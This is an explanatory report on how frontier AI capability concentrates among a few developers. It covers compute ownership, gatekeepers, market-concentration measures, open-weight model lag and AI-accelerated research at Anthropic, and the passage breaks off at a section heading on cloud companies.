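# Vendor access to data and the concentration of frontier AI capability in a few trusted companies

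## What are frontier AI, trusted vendors and concentration?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model learns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising documents or answering questions about chemistry. Building a frontier model takes data, skilled people and a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Only a handful of companies have built one, and all of them depend on other organisations for part of what they need.

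A gatekeeper decides which companies get those things. It may be a government department, a chip maker, a cloud company (one that rents out computing power in its data centres) or an AI developer choosing its own customers. A trusted vendor is a company that a gatekeeper has cleared to handle sensitive data or build consequential systems. "Trusted" refers only to this clearance, and a cleared company can still be careless. Concentration is how much of a market, an input or a capability a few organisations hold.

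### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that require different inputs. First, developers and hired data workers collect raw material, much of it from the public internet. They delete duplicates and harmful content and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. This stage requires labour and permission to collect from data sources.

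The next stage is pretraining. A language model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of argument. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a chip shortage severely limits this stage. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but is not very good at following instructions.

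Developers then refine the base model in a stage called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sometimes people judge the answers, but for mathematics and code a program can check them automatically, which costs less and leaves less room for dispute.

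The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as labour-intensive but only moderately compute-intensive, though its share of compute seems to be growing fast. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute rises from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026. Over the same period, pretraining's estimated share falls from 67 per cent to 7. These are an outsider's figures and partly a projection. If they are even roughly right, the shift matters for gatekeeping, because pretraining uses web data that most developers can read, whereas post-training needs specialised material that somebody may be able to withhold.

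Developers then build the trained model into a product by adding a chat window, filters, web search and often retrieval, which gives the model documents to read when it answers, without changing its parameters. Every answer uses compute, and models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer use more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving paying customers. Developers also study users' feedback and use it in later updates, so having many users gives a company data as well as income.

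Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can get close for much less money through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot by itself move the frontier forward. But because a strong model's answers can serve as training data, a developer that limits who may use its model also limits who may copy it.

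### The leading developers in December 2026

In June 2026, El Periódico's *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio de la inteligencia* (2026) listed thirteen companies leading the generative AI market: six American, six Chinese and one from the European Union. Five American developers stand out for how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated each developer's total at the end of 2025 in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

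| Developer | Models | Compute in use, millions of H100 equivalents (Epoch AI's median) | Whose hardware | Route to users and their data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 1.74 | Almost all rented | ChatGPT, about a billion users |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 family | 1.58 | Google's own, mostly chips of its own design | Google Search; the Gemini app, over 900 million monthly users |
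| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 1.19 | Almost all rented | Claude, sold directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Seven major releases in 2026 | 1.00 | Meta's own | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok | 0.62 | SpaceX's own | The social network X |

The ranges around these medians are wide. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether it or OpenAI had more. The models also change quickly. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted twelve major releases from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026).

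Google comes closest to controlling the whole AI supply chain. It designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and owns the search engine that much of the world uses to reach the internet. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* puts Google's share of all AI compute sold since 2022 at around 25 per cent, about three quarters of it on its own TPU chips. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on chips from Nvidia, which designs them but outsources the manufacturing to specialists such as Taiwan's TSMC.

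Anthropic is closer to the opposite case. Sales through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds made up 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to share-offering documents cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. In the filing, Anthropic describes the three as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

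The Chinese developers have mostly published open-weight models instead, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest open-weight model to date, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, makes the GLM series. DeepSeek makes the V4 models and is moving towards Huawei's chips. Alibaba, which also has a cloud business, makes the Qwen models. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes Hy3, and Xiaomi, better known for phones, makes MiMo. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis that also includes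 Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, MiniMax and StepFun. According to that analysis, 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in September 2025 started from a Chinese base model.

A company can stop releasing its models openly, and Alibaba has kept its large Qwen 4 model closed. Open release also does not close the gap in capability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65 points on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

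### What a gatekeeper can grant or refuse

Data is the oldest of four things that recur in disputes over access. Its holder can sell it, share it with a chosen partner or withhold it. According to Qian, the Chinese platforms WeChat and Rednote withhold their content by blocking outside crawlers (programs that copy web pages).

Compute is easier to police because the chips sit in data centres and come from few suppliers. In autumn 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai pushed back its releases, according to Tom's Hardware.

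Permission to run models on secure networks matters to companies that want government work. These networks carry secret or sensitive information separately from the public internet, and the people who work on them cannot use a model there without that permission, however good it is. The US Department of Defense, for instance, decides which suppliers' models may run on its classified systems.

The last is use of a model before the public gets it, or in a form the public never gets. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. Here the developer itself decides who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes have created a new centre of power in the security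 industry, where firms that used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure now also compete on access to models.

### Concentration of what?

People who say AI is concentrated may mean that a few firms have most of the customers, most of the chips, the best models, or the ability to decide what others may do. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

For markets there is a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page explains how competition authorities use it. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

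HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is their sum, 3,000 points. A market with a single firm would score 10,000, and one with many tiny firms would score close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader contributes more than half of the points with 40 per cent of the market. If the two smallest firms merged, their combined 30 per cent would contribute 900 points instead of 500, and the index would rise to 3,400. US authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

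The hard part of measuring concentration is deciding what counts as the market. Hindustan Times' *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* gave these shares of usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to the model of their choice: Google 27 per cent, DeepSeek 25.4, OpenAI 14.5, Alibaba's Qwen 5.3, Anthropic 4.3 and Xiaomi 3.4. Those six contribute about 1,640 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the smaller firms could add perhaps 70 more, so the platform counts as moderately concentrated. The shares are rough, because the same article credits Xiaomi with the single most used model, which hardly fits with 3.4 per cent. The two rankings probably cover different periods. Anthropic's share was small even though its Fable 5 stood first on the Artificial Analysis index in the same month. Customers who pay by the word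 often prefer a cheap model that is good enough. Revenue gives a different picture. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was among OpenRouter's five most used models, had revenue of $105 million in the whole of 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The measured concentration of inputs also depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data miss some chips. But the companies that own compute are different from those that use it. If the five developers in the table were the only users, their shares would give a concentration index of about 2,200, which indicates a highly concentrated market. Epoch AI also finds, however, that most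 AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. In that case, the same five would contribute fewer than 560 points to an index based on the world total.

Having an input does not by itself produce a leading model, either. Oracle owns many chips but trains no frontier model. Moonshot has a leading model, Kimi K3, but three days after unveiling it, the company stopped taking new subscribers because it had too few chips to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other companies run it on their own hardware.

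The ability to use good AI models can spread widely even when only a few firms can build frontier ones. According to Xinhua's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel said in November 2026 that countries can use existing AI systems or adapt open-weight models, and that building a frontier model is only one way to gain AI capability. A country that rents its AI can do much of what the builder can do, but only as long as the builder and its government allow it.

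Power here means the ability to refuse or block access, which market shares don't measure. In the summer of 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its strongest models. According to a software executive in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), the company could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, after the government approved. Anthropic had the capability throughout, but for a while it could not decide who used it. Companies can also gain power over their regulators. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list regulatory capture, where an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, as a danger separate from both high prices and the risk that one flawed model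 fails everywhere at once. They also think that a firm with few rivals may take more care over safety, so whether concentration helps or harms depends on which kind is at issue.

### Does trust produce capability, or capability trust?

Trusted companies tend to have strong models. One explanation is that a cleared vendor gets data, chips and demanding users that its rivals lack, and trains a better model with them. Another is that gatekeepers pick companies that are already good. Anthropic could become a gatekeeper in cybersecurity only because it had built a model that defenders wanted. Money could also explain both the trust and the strong models, since a rich company can afford the chips and the lawyers who handle the clearance. The explanation matters for policy because spreading access would also spread capability if access produces it. If gatekeepers only reward existing strength, wider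 access would change who gets contracts but leave frontier capability much the same.

A list of trusted companies cannot show whether access improves a company's models. Better evidence comes from cases where access changed for reasons unrelated to model quality. US chip restrictions come fairly close, but their effect is hard to isolate. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, despite the limits on the company's hardware. By late November, its successor trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In between, Washington had tightened the rules on rented chips, American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation and released better models of their own, and Artificial Analysis had changed how it calculates the index.

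## Why do so few companies build frontier AI, and do their leads last?

Economists mostly attribute the small number of frontier developers to the cost of building a model. Vipra and Korinek made this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model and outsiders estimated that it had cost more than $100 million to train. The argument explains fairly well why only a few companies reach the frontier, but less well why none has stayed far ahead of the others.

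### The natural-monopoly argument

A developer pays most of its bills before it has any customers. The training chips, data and salaries cost the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. Adapting the model to one business costs far less, partly because the business usually supplies its own data, and answering one more question costs less still. So the average cost of an answer falls as the number of answers rises. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and one cent per answer to run. A company that sells 10 billion answers has to charge 11 cents each to break even, while one that sells a trillion breaks even at 1.1 cents and can undercut the smaller company without losing money.

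The same model can plan holidays and find errors in software with minor changes, so a company can spread the cost of training it across many industries. A newcomer that serves only one industry competes against a company that also recovers its costs from all the others.

Even well-funded companies struggle to build frontier AI because the best chips, private data and experienced researchers are all scarce. Vipra and Korinek point out that learning to build a frontier model takes years, so a newcomer has to hire some of its people from the leaders, and those people rarely move to a weaker company without a large pay rise. In 2023 the two researchers considered the data that leaders gain from their users only a minor advantage.

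These costs point towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Taken literally, this means a single developer would be cheapest, since two companies that train similar models pay twice for much the same thing. Vipra and Korinek instead expected one or a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it, where models need less compute and the engineers who can build them are easier to find.

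Vipra and Korinek also worried about what leading companies might do to keep newcomers out. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for free at first, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said each chat probably cost the company a few cents. A company that sells below cost may be trying to win the market and raise prices later, or it may just be looking for users. Vipra and Korinek concede that the difference is hard to prove.

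### What has happened since 2023

A few companies still lead frontier AI, and none of them has a large lead. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading developers, and the same three used the most compute at the end of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) judged in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably only a few months apart.

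The forecast of intense competition behind the frontier has held up even better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a recurring survey by the organisation behind Firefox, estimates that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class costs about one sixtieth of what it did 45 months earlier. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. These prices may have a floor, though. In the same month DeepSeek more than doubled its output price, which Mozilla records as the first list-price rise by an open-weight developer.

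Anthropic's accounts also broadly fit the assumed cost structure. In the first half of 2026, it spent less than a fifth of its revenue on compute to serve paying customers, which left a large margin to pay for research and training. But each answer still costs far more to produce than another copy of ordinary software, so the advantage of size is perhaps a little weaker than it looked in 2023.

### How many developers can the market support?

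High fixed costs limit the number of firms, but the limit depends on how much customers will pay. A textbook model of free entry, in which new firms keep entering the market as long as they expect a profit, shows how.

Let *n* identical firms sell the same product. Demand is linear: if the firms sell a total quantity *Q*, the price is *a* − *bQ*. Each unit costs *c* to supply, and each firm also pays a fixed cost *F* to be in the market at all. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Its best choice is then

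q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

and the price ends up (a − c)/(n + 1) above running cost. Multiplying this margin by the quantity and subtracting the fixed cost gives each firm's profit:

profit = K/(n + 1)² − F, where K = (a − c)²/b

*K* is the size of the market. A firm with no rivals would earn a quarter of *K* before fixed costs. The square in the formula matters a lot because each new firm takes a share of the sales and also lowers the price for everyone.

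Suppose *K* is $400 billion a year. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year, and they are purely illustrative.

| Firms in the market | Each firm earns, before fixed cost | Profit if F is 10 | Profit if F is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 34.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 15.0 | −15.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 6.0 | −24.0 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 1.1 | −28.9 |
| 6 | 8.2 | −1.8 | −31.8 |

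The market supports five firms if the fixed cost is $10 billion, and a sixth would lose money. It supports only two if the fixed cost is $40 billion, and their margin over running cost is twice as large as it is with five firms.

At either level of fixed cost, the market is a natural monopoly because one firm could supply it most cheaply, yet it can support several competitors. Calling frontier AI a natural monopoly therefore doesn't settle how many developers will survive. That number depends on the ratio of market size (*K*) to fixed cost (*F*). If *K* rises from 400 to 1,600 and *F* from 10 to 40, the market still supports five developers. Rising training costs drive developers out only if they grow faster than the market.

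The example leaves out differences between products. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their general ability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Customers who prefer one product for a particular job don't all leave when a rival cuts its price, so there is room for more firms than the table suggests. Subsidies also support more firms, whether they come from a government that wants a national champion or a parent company with another source of profit. Investors who accept losses can keep a sixth firm running for years if they expect one of the other five to fail or the market to grow.

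Other omissions point the opposite way. Developers choose their own fixed cost, and if each responds to a bigger market by spending more to outdo the rest, growth in *K* won't bring in new firms. Competition could also be fiercer than the formula assumes. If identical firms kept undercutting each other, the price would fall to running cost and none of them would earn back the cost of training.

### How capability spreads

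The table also gives every firm the same fixed cost. In practice, a company that only matches last year's capability pays much less than the company that reached it first.

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the cost falls. Single benchmarks are of little use for this, since models go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test results and the formula

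score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50 per cent.

They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

C = k × log(training compute) + b

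Meta trained each of three generations of its LLaMA models with one recipe at several sizes. Differences within a generation therefore show the effect of compute alone, and they give an average *k* of 0.168. The part of capability not due to compute goes into *b*, which rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If chip prices stay the same, a model that costs $600 million in compute to train today would cost $100 million in a year and about $17 million in two.

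The factor of six is uncertain. The three LLaMA generations had only four models each. The oldest generation implies a fivefold yearly fall, and the newest implies a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no fall to a factor of 50.

Leaders benefit from better methods too, and they keep adding chips. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods alone could account for about 0.3 of that. A developer that adopted every new method but never bought another chip would fall about 0.25 units further behind the frontier each year, which is between five and six months of frontier progress. So cheaper training lets many companies match older frontier models, but it isn't enough by itself for them to match the current ones.

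Companies can try to catch up through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, but early results were mixed. In May 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection from competitors, because small models could learn from the answers of large ones. Its example was Alpaca, a small Meta model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output. Vipra and Korinek cite later work by Gudibande and colleagues, who found that such imitations handled general questions well but lacked the originals' breadth and depth. A company trying to catch up this way probably still needs a strong base model of its own.

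People also carry knowledge between companies. A newcomer that hires a leader's engineers pays heavily for them but gets methods that nobody has published. Published research used to spread much of this knowledge. Google's researchers described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI was the first to turn it into a successful product. After ChatGPT appeared, Google began to hold papers back until it had used the results in its products. As companies publish less, the people who know the methods become more valuable to rivals. It is hard to measure how much capability moves with them, because nobody can observe how the same laboratory would have done if they had stayed.

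### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the easiest of these channels to measure, since anyone can test them. Mozilla estimated in its September 2026 edition that they trail closed models by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on various tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to the closed models and another to the open ones, then measured how much later the open trend reached the same task length. It describes its computation as a simplified reproduction.

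The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Open models trail by 4.4 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. According to Mozilla, closed models have the advantage on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. A customer could use either kind for shorter tasks, and neither is reliable for longer ones.

Mozilla also finds that the open trend doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but there are good reasons to doubt that they will. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla's July edition put the average benchmark gap at 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August and close to zero in February 2025. Then closed developers improved their reasoning models,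 and the gap grew again to 3.3 points. Epoch AI likewise found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla promotes open models and that its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. Still, Epoch AI found nearly the same four-month gap using a different index. The more practical objection is that the figure applies to models that a cloud service runs for the customer, and few people who download the largest ones could run them themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

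The lag also depends on the skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity trailed the frontier by four to seven months, a shorter lag than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

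*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a public closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

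Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows each day until another open model comes out, so a figure taken on release day understates how far behind open developers usually are. As Raschka notes, the closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

This kind of measurement also gives the time since the leader passed the follower's present position, whereas a capability lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a related point with an example from June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 60. The two measures agree as long as everyone moves at a constant speed, but they differ if the leader speeds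 up.

Even a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handle about a third of AI use but receive only 4 per cent of the revenue. That estimate probably relies heavily on data from OpenRouter, where closed providers took 96 per cent of model revenue between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Capability explains only part of the revenue gap. In Mozilla's survey, developers who use open models get them into finished products less often than those who use closed ones, and Mozilla blames a lack of good tools for running open models.

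Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting protection from competitors, however many users they have. The revenue figures so far suggest that he is too dismissive. But the companies have to keep working to hold their lead, because a customer who pays extra for the best model this spring may be able to get an equivalent for less by autumn.

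### AI that speeds up AI research

Leads could last longer if the best models help their owners build the next ones. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that if models learned to improve themselves even a little at a time, technical change would become rapid and sustained, and only incumbents that invested still more in research, production and marketing would keep a durable advantage.

The best evidence that something like this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as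 fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

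METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger speed-ups in their own work, of up to 12 times. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

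METR compared Anthropic with its own past and not with its rivals, which is the most important limit on what the result can show about leads. If rivals also doubled their speed, Anthropic gained nothing on them. METR's closest calculation to a wider comparison includes models from all developers and gives an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR suggests that the difference may arise because earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent doubling is an artefact.

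Outsiders can't check much of METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it risked handing others a "road map". Anthropic evidently believes that its advantage lies partly in knowledge that rivals could use.

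The models themselves are harder to imitate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration came from internal models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October. Rivals had no access to these models, so they could not distil them.

### What happens to a four-month lead?

Suppose a leader starts four months ahead of its follower and then, thanks to AI, moves twice as fast. After a year, the follower has made 12 months of progress by its own efforts, and the leader has made what would be 24 months of progress at the follower's normal pace. If half of the leader's extra 12 months leaks out through staff moves, distillation or published work, the follower gains another 6 months and reaches 18. The leader, with its head start, is at 28, so its lead has grown from four months to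 ten.

In general, if the leader starts *L* months ahead and moves *s* times as fast, and a share *λ* of its extra progress leaks, then after *t* months

lead = L + (s − 1)(1 − λ)t

The table gives the result for a leader at double speed. The last column shows the lag as Raschka would measure it, which is the time since the leader passed the follower's current level.

| Share of extra progress that leaks | Lead after a year, in months of normal progress | Lag on a backward-looking chart, in months |
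|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8 |
| A quarter | 13 | 6.5 |
| Half | 10 | 5 |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3.5 |
| All | 4 | 2 |

So the lead could quadruple or not grow at all, depending only on how much of the extra progress leaks. It also varies with speed. If half the extra progress leaks, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a lead of 5.8 to 16 months.

The last column shows how the published figures can understate growth in a lead. In the central case the lead grows two and a half times, but the measured lag rises only from four months to five, because a faster leader covers the same distance in less time. A steady lag of four months is therefore weak evidence that leads are stable. If the leader has doubled its pace, the same lag means the real distance has doubled too.

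If the leader had a four-month lead a year ago and then doubled its speed, Raschka's figure of 93 days would fit leakage of around four fifths, which would be good news for followers. But his chart includes only public models, so followers will look closer than they are if leaders keep their best models in-house for longer. METR's estimate, by contrast, relies partly on unreleased models. Infobae reports that Anthropic's own published figure, from before the newest internal models, was 1.7 times.

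The commentator thezvi expects something more drastic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's result puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its own successors without human help, less than a year away. The formula above would then be far too conservative, because it assumes the leader's speed is constant. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

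Followers have AI too, however. If a follower's own models made its research one and a half times as fast, the lead after a year would be ten months, even if nothing leaked from the leader. If they made it twice as fast, the lead would stay at four months. How much the lead grows therefore depends heavily on whether a model that is a few months behind is nearly as useful to researchers as the newest one. METR's study can't settle that because it covers only one company.

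## Who decides which developers get computing power?

A developer trying to catch up needs chips to test its ideas, even if it has good researchers and good AI tools, and money alone is not enough to secure them. A chip manufacturer, a chip designer, a cloud company, an electricity grid operator or a government can each delay a developer.

### From the factory to the training run

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It sells manufacturing capacity to chip designers such as Nvidia, and a designer that books too little cannot fill all its orders. Each chip also needs stacks of fast memory and a packaging process that joins them to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two designs can need very different amounts of each, so a memory shortage may stop production of one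 designer's chips and barely affect another's.

According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. When orders exceed supply, Nvidia chooses which to fill first. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips of their own design.

Most chips then go to a large cloud company, which can rent them out or keep them. Google does both. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Meta also has to divide its compute between AI development and other products, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that it used about half of its AI compute to choose which adverts and posts to show. Executives at Google and Meta decide how much compute their AI laboratories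 get, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to negotiate contracts for theirs.

Investors pay for chips long before they produce any revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that such spending now takes most of their operating profits. Companies that rent computing power also need patient investors. In April, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. Anthropic has since become a very heavy spender too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

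A finished data centre is useless without electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimated that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value. An operator should be willing to pay at least double the usual US power price to open a year sooner. So the officials and grid companies who control permits and connections probably matter more than whoever sets energy prices. Leading systems are much bigger than Carnegie's example. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus, the largest in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

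Nvidia and the cloud companies mainly decide which developers get computing power, while TSMC and the grid operators mostly limit the total supply. The US government can overrule all of them.

### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used between 10 and 15 per cent of the capacity in operation. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's September medians. That is 38 per cent of the 16 million estimate and 51 per cent of the 12 million estimate.

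OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both companies kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, their combined share, now perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, would double in two and a half years. The hourly price of renting a chip, which universities and start-ups also pay, rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thinks the two companies are the most likely cause.

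Computing power is divided even more unevenly among countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the American share at 60 to 63 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures measure where the chips are, which is only a rough guide to who uses them, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and a European one can rent them in Virginia.

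### What cloud companies get in return

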